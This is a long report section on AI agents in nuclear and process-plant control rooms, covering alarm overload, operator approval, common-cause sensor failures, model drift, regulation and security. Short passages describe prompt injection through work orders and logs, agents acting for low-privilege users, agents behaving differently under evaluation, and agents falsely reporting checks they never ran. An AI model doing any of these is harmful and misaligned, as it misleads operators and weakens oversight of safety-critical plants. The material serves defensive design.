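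An agent could have helped by replacing dozens of those alarms with one message about what they had in common. Its message could also have been one more alarm on top of the 275. And if it had trusted the valve's indicated position, it might have given the operators a clear but wrong summary, which they would have had little time to question.

Even on a quiet night, operators have limited room for extra alarms. One alarm every ten minutes comes to 72 in a 12-hour shift, and the imperfect overload detector from the earlier example would account for 42 of them, leaving 30 for the plant's own alarms.

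### When a person must approve

Requiring approval means that nothing happens until a person agrees, but it may not solve the problem of wrong advice. Approval is itself a task, and designs such as NuHF-Claw require it when the operator is already struggling.

In *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance*, Pan, Yang and colleagues interrupted people diagnosing faults on a nuclear simulator. The interruptions included audio messages, alarms that needed confirmation and questions about plant readings. Complex interruptions were consistently more disruptive than simple ones. A request to approve a plan resembles a complex interruption, because the operator has to stop, read the plan, compare it with the plant's state and decide.

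Responding to the agent takes up the crew's time. In the earlier example of a 10-minute job with 15 minutes available and an error factor of 2, 17% of crews ran out of time. Six approvals of 20 seconds each would use two minutes and raise that share to 27%, unless the advice saves the crew some work. The agent could ask once for the whole plan, but the crew would then be approving six actions with one hurried "yes".

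Approval is useful only if people refuse when they should. The nursing experiment suggests that they often won't, although it measured their concern on a scale rather than how many wrong recommendations they rejected. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes closer to testing an approval decision. Its 35 participants worked through 12 descriptions of medical emergencies: three without AI, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with both a summary and a recommendation. The researchers deliberately made some recommendations wrong, so the simulated system was 75% accurate, and warned participants only that it could occasionally make mistakes.

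A plant would need to run the same kind of test with its own crews, because neither study gives a catch rate for licensed operators under time pressure. The error rate in the test also matters, because when advice is 75% accurate, participants see a wrong recommendation fairly soon and have a reason to stay alert. If a plant agent is right 98% of the time, an operator sees 49 good proposals for each bad one. If that agent makes 200 proposals a month and operators catch three-quarters of the bad ones, an average of one bad action a month still gets through.

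The approval log won't reveal this. If operators approve everything, the agent may be excellent or the operators may have stopped reading.

An operator who approves an agent's action also needs evidence from a source the agent did not use. At Three Mile Island, if an agent and an operator had both relied on the misleading valve light, they would have agreed with each other. Asking the operator to check a second reading, such as the temperature of the pipe below the valve, takes longer but makes the approval a separate check.

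### What might help

Sending fewer messages is the best-supported remedy, though the evidence for it is modest. Alarm prioritisation appeared to reduce failures in the formaldehyde plant's alarm flood, and the industry's alarm limits are based on the same idea. An agent could stay silent unless its message would change what the operator does next. It could also replace alarms instead of adding to them, as long as operators can still see the originals.

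Showing operators the evidence is a more popular idea. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display that always shows the leading diagnosis and whether the plant meets the entry conditions for the matching procedure. The operator can also call up other possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings behind each one, the time left before the reactor would trip, and checks for faulty instruments. In the pump example, the display might rank a leak first and a pump trip second, then show that the entry conditions for the leak procedure are not met.

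The layout keeps the first screen simple, but it shows the leading diagnosis in a yellow panel and lists the alternatives only if the operator selects that panel. Given the nurses' experience with the red bar, this looks risky, because an operator who trusts the yellow panel has no reason to open the list that would cast doubt on it. Showing the top two candidates together might work better, especially when their confidence levels are close. Cho and Lee's work covers how the display was designed and built, so its effect on operators' decisions still needs to be tested.

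The Ohio State University researchers want a machine to show people where its model of the world is wrong, even when it has not detected the error itself. An agent can do this by showing its assumptions, for example "pump A available, according to the work order at 22:10". An operator who saw the pump tagged out at midnight would spot the mistake at once. Showing assumptions is likely to be more useful than a paragraph defending the diagnosis.

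Crews can also practise disagreeing with the agent. Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier work in which training that included an automation failure changed how people performed with the automation, though none of their 18 experiments used such training. In a simulator, instructors could have the agent give a wrong diagnosis without warning and see whether anyone objects. They would need to mix in sound advice, or crews would learn to reject whatever the agent recommends on training days. The sessions would also measure how often the plant's own crews catch a wrong diagnosis, which can't be measured from the approval log.

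### Several agents in the room

These problems multiply when a crew works with several agents at once. Hildebrandt considers a shared "workroom", a set of chat spaces where operators and specialised agents discuss a nuclear plant while it runs. One agent watches the alarms, another finds procedures, a third challenges weak claims, and a coordinator combines the results into a briefing. The agents can read plant data but cannot operate anything. The paper is a design argument and includes no experiment, although it draws on decades of research into conversation, teamwork and automation.

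Human teams know roughly when to speak, but language models do not reliably learn this. If every agent receives every message, several may answer the same question before seeing each other's replies. Those answers can then prompt further answers that nobody needs. Agents also rely on plant data from a single moment, so if pump B trips while an agent is composing its answer, even a well-reasoned answer may be wrong by the time it appears.

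Side discussions can leave the agents with conflicting accounts of the plant's condition. In an example from Hildebrandt that resembles the night shift, the agents discussing procedures assume a pump is available, while those discussing alarms have established that it is not. Each discussion makes sense by itself, but a summary that leaves out this conflict would pass the mistake on to the crew.

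Hildebrandt's remedy is to control which agents respond. A message can go to one named agent instead of the whole room, and each agent can have a limited number of turns. An agent with nothing to add sends a "pass" with a reason, such as "outside my role" or "already answered". The system logs the pass without triggering more replies. The pass lets the crew distinguish an agent that checked and found nothing from one that crashed.

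The agents' authority needs similar limits. A procedure agent can quote the conditions for entering a procedure, but it should not assert that the plant meets them unless someone has checked the current readings. Each claim about the plant should state its source and a time. The record of what the agents looked up would also help the crew spot false reports like those from the dry-air plant, because they could see that an agent had never made the check it described.

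The agent that challenges the others is harder to rely on. In the OperAItor experiment, having a language model review its own proposals was a poor safeguard, and a reviewer built on the same model as the other agents may miss the same errors they do. Agents can also adopt one another's framing and agree before the evidence justifies it.

A shift supervisor called to the control room 20 minutes into an event cannot read hundreds of messages while the coolant warms. Hildebrandt proposes letting people ask what has changed since they left, what the agents disagree about, which claims are based on current data and which decisions are waiting for a human. They could also pause the agents' discussion while they inspect the evidence.

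Hildebrandt wants summaries to keep observations separate from interpretations, and it would be sensible for such a briefing to show newcomers the readings first and the crew's theory afterwards. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor arriving for the next shift brought a fresh view, which the crew could have lost if a briefing had opened with "the system has too much water." A plant could test the order by sending operators into a simulated event halfway through and asking them what is wrong.

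This coordination takes effort, and Hildebrandt recommends several agents only where the work divides naturally. For simple questions, a single agent is usually easier to check and supervise.

### An error probability that depends on the agent

Once a crew has an adviser, the human error probability (HEP) that analysts estimated without one no longer describes that crew. Suppose the crew in the made-up plant would fail to restart pump B 2% of the time unaided. An agent is right 95% of the time, and its advice cuts the failure rate to 0.5%. The other 5% of the time it is wrong, and the crew fails in 30% of those cases. The new HEP is:

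0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.02

The number has not changed, but about three-quarters of the remaining failures now occur when the agent is wrong. Training the crew to find the screen faster would prevent very few of them.

The agent can also link errors that used to be separate. Suppose the crew must start the backup cooling if it fails to restart pump B, and that the same rates apply to both jobs. If the two errors were independent, the chance of both would be 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But an agent that has misread the event will probably give bad advice on both jobs. If it is either right about both or wrong about both, the chance of two errors is:

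0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0045

That is eleven times higher, even though the human error probability (HEP) for each job is the same. Human reliability analysts already check whether operators carry a mistaken picture of the plant from one task to the next. With an agent, they would also have to ask whether the mistake came from the agent, and whether the colleague they are counting on to correct it is reading the same screen.

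The unaided HEP may not stay at 2% either. If the crew loses practice, it could perform worse without the agent than it did before the agent arrived, so an analyst who models the agent's breakdown with the old HEP would be too optimistic.

Records from the running plant can't easily confirm these numbers, because they don't show why an error didn't happen. Suppose an agent issues 100 warnings, each predicting a 30% chance of failure, and the crews fail five times. The records would look the same whether the warnings prevented 25 errors or the agent overestimated the risk and the crews would have failed only five times anyway.

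An agent that learns from those records could make matters worse. It would learn that tired operators facing a low-flow alarm rarely make mistakes, without accounting for the effect of its own warnings. It might then lower its estimate of the risk and stop warning them.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need similar cases in which the crew receives no advice. Withholding a warning during a real emergency would be hard to defend, but a simulator study can do it at random. If warnings cut the failure rate from 30% to 5%, about 35 runs with advice and 35 without would probably show it. Ordinary HEPs are lower, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take roughly 2,300 runs in each group, far more than the handful of crews in most simulator studies could provide.

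## How can the monitor itself fail or be attacked?

A crew that relies on an always-on agent also relies on its sensors, network and software. A fault in any of these can cause the agent to give bad advice or take a wrong action, and many of these faults are hard to see from the control room.

| Where the fault enters | How it shows itself | Could the operator notice? | What contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
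| Sensors | One reading conflicts with others | Yes, if the display shows a second, independent reading | Comparing sensors; limits on what the agent can change |
| Data path | Readings freeze, arrive late or carry the wrong label | Often not, because the numbers look normal | Time stamps; checks against related readings |
| Model | The same readings produce different advice, or errors slowly increase | Rarely, within one shift | Fixed versions; replayed events; a non-AI fallback |
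| Memory | An old mistake reappears in new advice | Only if the agent shows where a fact came from | Expiry times; fresh checks of the plant's condition |
| Link to the plant | Silence, late answers, or commands that nobody on shift expected | Silence is easy to mistake for good news | A regular "still running" signal; one-way links; manual control |

### One false sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system acted on a false reading. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It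 operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The left sensor had replaced one that gave trouble three days earlier, and a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The reading also made the captain's airspeed and altitude indications disagree with the first officer's.

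When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed the movement with switches on the control wheels, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. After a short period with the flaps extended, this cycle repeated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

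A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. Their captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings. But according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the crew did not report the stabiliser fault, and the next crew knew nothing about it.

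On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The flight data suggest that this crew did use the cutout switches, but the nose was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, they apparently reconnected the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

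Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement. Indonesian investigators found that the assumed response time was three seconds, as AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating a sensor fault, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings that a false reading would cause. The real crews had to deal with the stick shaker, conflicting instruments and heavy controls at the same time. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this.

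### Which lessons carry over to plants

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the redesign in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Most of the changes have a fairly direct equivalent for an agent that can change a plant's settings:

| Original problem | Change to the aircraft | Equivalent for a plant agent |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS ignores a sensor that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees | Check a second, independent measurement before acting |
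| MCAS acted again after pilots corrected it | It acts once per high-angle event | Ask before repeating a change that an operator has reversed |
| Repeated movements added up | A limit leaves pilots enough control using the column alone | Cap the total change as well as each step |
| Safety depended on a fast response from the crew | A cross-check between flight computers stops false stabiliser commands | Keep the plant safe even if the operator responds late |
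| Many aircraft gave no warning that the sensors disagreed | The warning works on every aircraft | Show the disagreement to the crew |

Joo and Kim's safety layer for the dry-air plant already capped the total change and checked for recent changes by other people. Plants could also learn from Boeing's simulator tests. A test of whether a crew can catch a false intervention should include every alarm that the same fault would cause.

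If the Boeing 737 MAX's two sensors disagree, the software can't tell which is right, so it disables MCAS. This is safe because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. This approach is harder to apply in a plant, which can switch off an agent that only gives advice but may need its emergency cooling just when the readings conflict. Such equipment needs enough independent sensors to keep working when one is wrong, for example by acting when two out of three agree.

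MCAS also followed fixed rules, so engineers could reproduce the fault and test the correction. Even so, the FAA's review took more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours. A language model may respond differently to the same readings, which makes it harder to show that a correction has worked. However, plant operators often have more time than pilots just after takeoff, so asking them to confirm an action is more practical.

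### When agreement proves nothing

In a common-cause failure, one fault affects several things that should be independent. On the Lion Air flight, a single sensor drove both MCAS and the captain's stick shaker. Anyone who took the shaker as confirmation that the nose was too high would have been counting the same evidence twice.

The same thing could happen in the made-up plant. Suppose pump B's flow meter sticks at a normal reading after the pump stops. The agent reports that pump B is running, the operator's display shows normal flow, and the safety gate finds nothing wrong with the agent's plan to turn off the backup cooling. All three agree because they rely on the same meter. A gate that simulates the next 30 minutes would make the same mistake, because its simulation would start with the pump running.

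Adding a second meter helps only as much as the two meters are independent. Suppose each gives a false normal reading one time in a thousand:

- If the meters fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.
- If 5% of each meter's failures have a cause that affects both, the chance is about 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005.

The shared causes make a double failure about fifty times more likely. A technician might calibrate both meters with the same faulty tool, or both might use the same power supply. Adding a third meter of the same type would do little about these causes. Checking the meters against a different kind of evidence, such as the pump motor's current or the coolant temperature, would help more.

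This is also why engineers keep protection systems independent of the control systems that normally run the plant. If both used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the control system would keep raising the pressure and the protection system would never respond. Separate sensors, power supplies, cables and logic make it much less likely that one fault will cause an emergency and also disable the protection against it.

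An agent that adjusts the plant belongs on the control side. It can read the protection system's measurements, but it should have no way to change or block what that system does. The protection system should not depend on the agent for anything.

### Old or mislabelled data

A working sensor is no help if its readings change or stall on the way to the agent. Plants store past readings in a database called a historian, and an agent may read from a copy of it on another network. If the copying stops at 3:58, then at 4:02 the agent could still see pump B's last normal flow, while the operator, whose screen is connected directly to the control system, would see the flow falling.

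Labels can also be wrong. If a technician reconnects two flow meters the wrong way round, pump A's flow will appear under pump B's name. Both numbers will look reasonable, so the operator and the agent might not notice until one pump stops.

*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends checks that admit only data with the expected structure and values. These checks would catch a missing number or an impossible flow, but not an old reading or two swapped labels. To catch an old reading, the agent needs to know when the original measurement was taken, because the copy's arrival time could make it look new. Comparing related measurements, as PRO-AID does, makes swapped labels easier to catch. If pump B's motor draws no current while its flow reads normal, something is wrong with the data or the meters.

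People can make the same kind of comparison. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. Someone standing next to pump B could tell the control room whether it was running.

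### Models that drift or change overnight

A model can become less accurate even if its software doesn't change. CISA's guidance calls this drift and traces it to data that the original training did not cover, for example after a change to the production process. In the made-up plant, a new part might make pump B's normal flow less steady, and an agent trained on the old pattern might start to report the normal flow as a fault.

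Slow drift is hard to detect by counting mistakes. The agent in an earlier example made 200 proposals a month and got 98% of them right. If its accuracy fell to 96%, its mistakes would rise from about four a month to about eight. But an agent that was still 98% accurate would, by chance, make eight or more mistakes in about one month in twenty. The plant would also need a reliable count of the mistakes, which it can't get from an approval log.

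CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and deciding in advance how poor its performance can get before the plant returns to a non-AI system. It also recommends updating models with new plant data. But a model that keeps learning from recent readings may come to treat a slowly failing pump as normal, much as staff at Three Mile Island got used to a hot pipe below a leaking valve.

A supplier can cause a much more sudden change by replacing the model. In Rosenthal's distillation tests, the size of the agent's errors depended heavily on which language model it used. After such a replacement, an operator coming back on shift might see the same screen and not know that the advice now came from a different model.

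CISA wants contracts to give plant owners details of a product's AI features and control over when those features are on. It also wants suppliers to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. Plant owners should go further and require notice of every new version, because a change that improves a model on most tasks may make it worse at one that matters to the plant. Before switching, engineers can test both versions on the same recorded events. They should run each event several times, since language models usually include some randomness and a single different answer is weak evidence that the versions differ.

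Replays are an incomplete test. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. It recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one that worked. A plant can do this only if the supplier still offers the old version or the plant has its own copy.

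### Mistakes that stay in memory

An agent with a memory can repeat a mistake long after the cause is gone. Suppose a work order shows at 22:10 that pump A is back in service, and the agent saves "pump A available". At midnight a technician finds a leak and tags the pump out again. At 04:02, when pump B stops, the agent relies on its saved note and advises the operator to start pump A.

The note may also have spread by then. If the agent used it to write a summary for the shift supervisor and later saved that summary, its memory would contain two records listing pump A as available. They would look like separate sources, but both would come from the same work order. In a system with several agents, the others might also have accepted the summary as true.

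The agent should recheck the plant's records for anything that can change during a shift, instead of relying on memory. An expiry time on each saved fact would force it to do so. When someone corrects a mistake, the software has to find the conclusions that depended on it, just as staff who correct a risk monitor have to recalculate its cumulative total. Restoring the memory to an earlier state is quicker, but it erases anything true the agent has learned since.

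### Outages and late answers

The screen shows no alerts when an agent has nothing to report, but also when it has crashed. A regular signal can show that the program is running, but the program might still be stuck on old data. Showing the time of the last completed check and the age of the readings it used would be more useful.

A late answer can be worse than none because the plant may have changed. KRAIL's answers, for example, can be delayed by up to 150 seconds. Each recommendation should expire after a set time, or sooner if an important reading changes. The safety gate should apply the same rule to commands, including those that a slow network has delayed.

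If the agent loses its connection partway through a job, for example after stopping one pump but before starting another, leaving everything as it is could be dangerous. Engineers need to decide beforehand whether the ordinary control system should finish the sequence, reverse it or hand it to the crew.

CISA recommends that AI-enabled processes return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This may only cause a delay in an office, but an agent in a control room is most likely to be uncertain during an unusual event, so it would refer the problem to the crew when they were busiest and perhaps out of practice. Crews therefore need to rehearse working without the agent during an emergency as well as on a quiet shift.

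### More ways in for an attacker

An agent connected to operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment) gives attackers another target. The NCSC recommends switching on connections only when staff need them, but an always-on agent needs its data connection on all the time.

An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model follows them. An agent needs work orders, tagging records and the shift log to determine the plant configuration, but each document it reads gives an attacker another place to hide instructions. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, filters on incoming text are only a partial defence. The agent's permissions should therefore be set outside the model, where no document can change them.

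The harm an attacker can do then depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that only reads data might leak it or mislead the crew, while one with write access could change how the plant operates. The Australian guidance describes how someone with few permissions can get an agent with many to act for them, leaving a log that looks legitimate. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and preventing them from writing to the logs. CISA adds that logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. In *PLCBench* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that AI agents with network access to real industrial controllers caused sustained harm to a simulated process in 75 of 240 runs.

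The agencies are cautious about how much agents should do. The Australian guidance, which is mainly about office and business systems, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. CISA's guidance, which is about plants, concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

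Both CISA and the NCSC favour sending data out of the plant without letting anything back in. In the NCSC's arrangement, the plant copies its historian through a one-way link to a separate network, and outside systems read only the copy. For high-risk sites, the link can be a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, so a mistake in the software settings can't reverse the flow.

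In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues keep AI even further from the equipment. Their agents look for security weaknesses in a simulated nuclear plant that is separate from any live one.

An agent that receives plant data through a data diode can still diagnose faults, raise alerts and recommend actions on its own screen. It cannot hold an operator's command, change a setting or start a pump, so it is limited to the first four rungs of the ladder of interventions. The diode does not check whether the data are true, though, and an operator can still act on bad advice from the agent.

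An agent that changes settings needs a connection to the plant, and staff need to be able to cut it during an attack. The NCSC asks owners to consider whether a new connection will make the plant harder to isolate. Disconnecting the agent will stop the attacker, but the crew may no longer be able to run the plant without it.

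## What do plants use today, and what do the rules allow?

Nuclear plants mainly use language models to search documents. The few AI systems that change settings on real equipment run in buildings and chemical plants, or on small test facilities. American and European rules do not ban an always-on agent outright, but they become much stricter once an agent can affect a reactor's power or a safety function.

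### A document assistant for the American fleet

In August 2026, the start-up Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for American nuclear plants. It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes its two tools. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning, so it can find a relevant event even if the record uses different words from the query. NIVA also draws on proprietary material such as corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

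Atomic Canyon describes no connection to telemetry or plant controls. NIVA also answers only when someone asks, so it is not an always-on agent, and it reaches the "display" rung of the ladder at most. It could still be valuable. With such a tool in 1978, engineers might have found the Davis-Besse event before the Three Mile Island accident, but only if they had thought to search for cases of pressure falling while the pressuriser filled.

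A third tool, for troubleshooting, would more directly influence what engineers do to the equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it will suggest what may have failed, and that engineers will check its citations against plant records before they act. That amounts to recommending an action, though engineers will usually have hours to check it. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation to an NRC symposium in March, scheduled the module for the second quarter of the year. At the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

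Atomic Canyon says that the launch moves AI "from pilot testing into everyday operational use". This is fair if "operational" means that staff use it at work. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, was among the early users in a six-month pilot. The launch coverage gives no error rate. Nuclear Engineering International says earlier field-testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved that the AI could interpret nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no figures either.

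### AI in the training simulator

Nuclearn, which makes AI for the nuclear industry, and GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators, have announced that they will combine their products. According to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, they plan to let instructors describe a scenario in ordinary language and have the software build it. Afterwards, the software would summarise the crew's performance and write quizzes based on it. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to develop decision support for operators and tools that look for early signs of equipment faults or of crews drifting from procedures.

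The October 2026 announcement includes no results. A mistake in a simulator can't immediately damage the plant, but it can teach a crew the wrong lesson, as happened before Three Mile Island. An instructor should therefore check an AI-written scenario against the plant's physics, and a summary against the simulator's log.

### Changing a reactor's power from another state

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. A team in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power over a link routed through a cloud computing centre in Virginia. At first, an ordinary digital control loop calculated the adjustments. The researchers then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nobody on site moved a control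 rod by hand during the adjustments.

The commands went to an auxiliary rod, not to the reactor's own three control rods. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), the auxiliary rod contains indium foil and belongs to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. Moving it slightly changes the reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or shrinks. A computer model of the reactor receives measurements from the control system through a data diode and can send commands only to the test rig.

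People chose the target power, and the software worked out how to move the rod to reach it. One of the controllers that Theos and colleagues describe plans those movements within limits on reactor power, the reactivity that the rod can add, and how fast the power may change. Those limits are part of the controller, so a fault in its software could stop them from working. The reactor's separate protection does not depend on that software. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a case study by the system's maker, says that the reactor shuts down automatically if certain measurements go too high or too low. Idaho National Laboratory says that the reactor's safety controls took precedence, though it does not describe what the operators on site could override.

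The remote link creates problems that a controller inside the plant would not have. The designers want the whole loop, from measurement to command, to take less than a second. Encrypted communication took about 0.39 seconds on average in their tests. The most detailed physics simulations take hours, so the live system uses faster approximations. If measurements stop arriving, a program estimates the reactor's state from its last known condition until they return. That works for a short gap, but the estimate can't include anything unexpected that happens in the meantime.

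The test shows that software hundreds of miles away can make small corrections to a real reactor's power, but not that it could run a power station. PUR-1 produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), and the goal was to smooth out small fluctuations. A commercial reactor also has far more heat to remove after a shutdown, so a mistake could still cause harm after the chain reaction stops.

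### Where current systems stand

Process plants have gone further. In 2022, the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR reported that reinforcement-learning software had controlled a distillation column for 35 days, setting valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, adopted the software for regular use in 2023. Like the chiller controller BCOOLER, the software performs one defined task and doesn't read work orders or communicate with the crew.

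| System | Highest rung | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIVA's two assistants | Display, on request | In use at American nuclear plants |
| NIVA's troubleshooting tool | Recommend an action | In development at the August 2026 launch |
| Nuclearn and GSE training tools | None on a live plant | Announced in October 2026 |
| PUR-1 power control | Change a setting within limits | Research test on a small reactor |
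| Language-model agent on the South Korean dry-air plant | Change a setting within limits | Research test |
| Yokogawa's column controller | Change a setting within limits | Regular use since 2023 |

None of these systems acts on safety equipment, and none estimates the state of the operators.

### Who may move a reactor's controls

American law treats a reactor's controls differently from the rest of the plant. In the 2025 edition of the federal regulations, 10 CFR 50.54 contains three requirements that matter most for an agent:

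- Only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate the controls, with an exception for supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power.
- Anyone who uses other equipment that may affect reactivity or power needs the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.
- A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating.

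A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026. A plant owner should therefore check the wording in force before relying on any of these provisions.

The first requirement does not prohibit automation. Reactors have long had automatic systems that move control rods, and the NRC reviews them as part of the plant's design. But the requirement is written as if whoever manipulates the controls is a person who could hold a licence. It includes no test for when a learning system that chooses its own rod movements is doing a licensed operator's job.

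The second requirement covers more equipment than it might seem to. In a pressurised-water reactor, drawing more steam for the turbine cools the water that returns to the core, which usually raises the reactor's power. An agent with access only to turbine settings could therefore change reactivity without moving a control rod. Adjusting the feedwater can have a similar effect. Before giving an agent control of any setting, engineers need to trace how that setting affects the core.

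The regulation also leaves open whether an operator must approve each change or could approve a band in the morning and let the agent work inside it all day. Under the second arrangement, the operator would know much less about what the agent was doing at any moment. It is also unclear whether the consent requirement applies to Purdue's auxiliary rod. The rod is experimental equipment outside the reactor's control system, which suggests that it does, but the rod also affects reactivity directly, as "controls" do.

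Alerts and recommendations fit these requirements easily because they leave the controls with the operator. It is harder to classify an agent that holds an operator's command until the operator confirms it, because the agent doesn't manipulate the controls but can delay the only person the law allows to operate them.

### When a plant change needs approval

Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner of an American nuclear plant can make some changes without asking the NRC. The owner first checks whether the change affects the plant or its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them. If it could adversely affect a function described in that report, the owner assesses it against eight criteria. The owner needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or could cause a malfunction with a result that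 nobody has analysed. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment.

A document search tool would probably pass the first check. An agent that displays diagnoses in the control room might not pass if operators would rely on it for an action that the safety analysis assumes they will take. An agent that changes settings would face the full assessment. One difficulty is that it could change several settings at once. The existing analysis may cover pump B stopping and a valve closing as separate malfunctions, but one bad decision by the agent could cause both.

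The likelihood criterion is a more basic problem because an owner can hardly show that an increase is minimal without some idea of how often the agent will fail, and regulators acknowledge that nobody has a method for calculating that. An owner could instead limit the agent's connections so that no agent failure could affect the function. The safety argument would then depend on engineering that inspectors can check, and it would still be valid after the supplier replaced the language model. An argument that depends on the model's performance needs another review for each new version.

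The same regulation covers tests and experiments that the safety analysis does not describe, so a live trial would fall under the regulation even if the plant called it a pilot. The maintenance rule, which already governs risk monitors, would also still apply.

### New reactor designs

Part 53 is the NRC's separate set of rules for new reactors, including designs that need little or no human action to stay safe. In the version the agency proposed in October 2024, a plant that met strict conditions on its need for human action could use "generally licensed" operators. The company would train and qualify them under an NRC-approved programme, and the NRC would not license each person. The proposal would also let a reactor follow changes in electricity demand if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system could block unsafe requests from the grid.

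This would give software a recognised role in deciding whether to change a reactor's power, but it would not approve a language model for that job. The flexibility is allowed because these designs should stay safe even if nobody acts or someone acts wrongly. That reasoning would not apply to an older plant that depends on its crew to start the backup cooling.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

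Regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI and published principles for using it. The 2024 paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC contains high-level principles for developers and plant owners, which are not binding. In Britain, an owner must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, whatever technology the plant uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2025 report on deploying AI contains advice and is not one of the agency's safety standards.

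In early 2025, an NRC official said that few consensus standards existed for AI in nuclear plants and called current safety and engineering principles "a perfect starting point" (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). The NRC had finished an assessment of gaps in its own framework in October 2024. Nuclear Engineering International describes several gaps in the agency's regulatory guides. AI may need more testing before operation than the guides call for, and the guidance on periodic testing and monitoring may also need changes. The guidance on breathable air in control rooms would also need review if a plant had no crew.

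The NRC's list of AI accomplishments, updated in October 2026, includes a steering committee, a strategic plan and a September workshop, but no rule for AI in reactors.

The most relevant international work for an always-on agent is an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Regulators, plant owners and technology specialists worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. The case also covered security, environmental protection and safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. Such an exercise lets a regulator and an owner find out early if they disagree about what counts as evidence, but it doesn't authorize any real plant to use the system.

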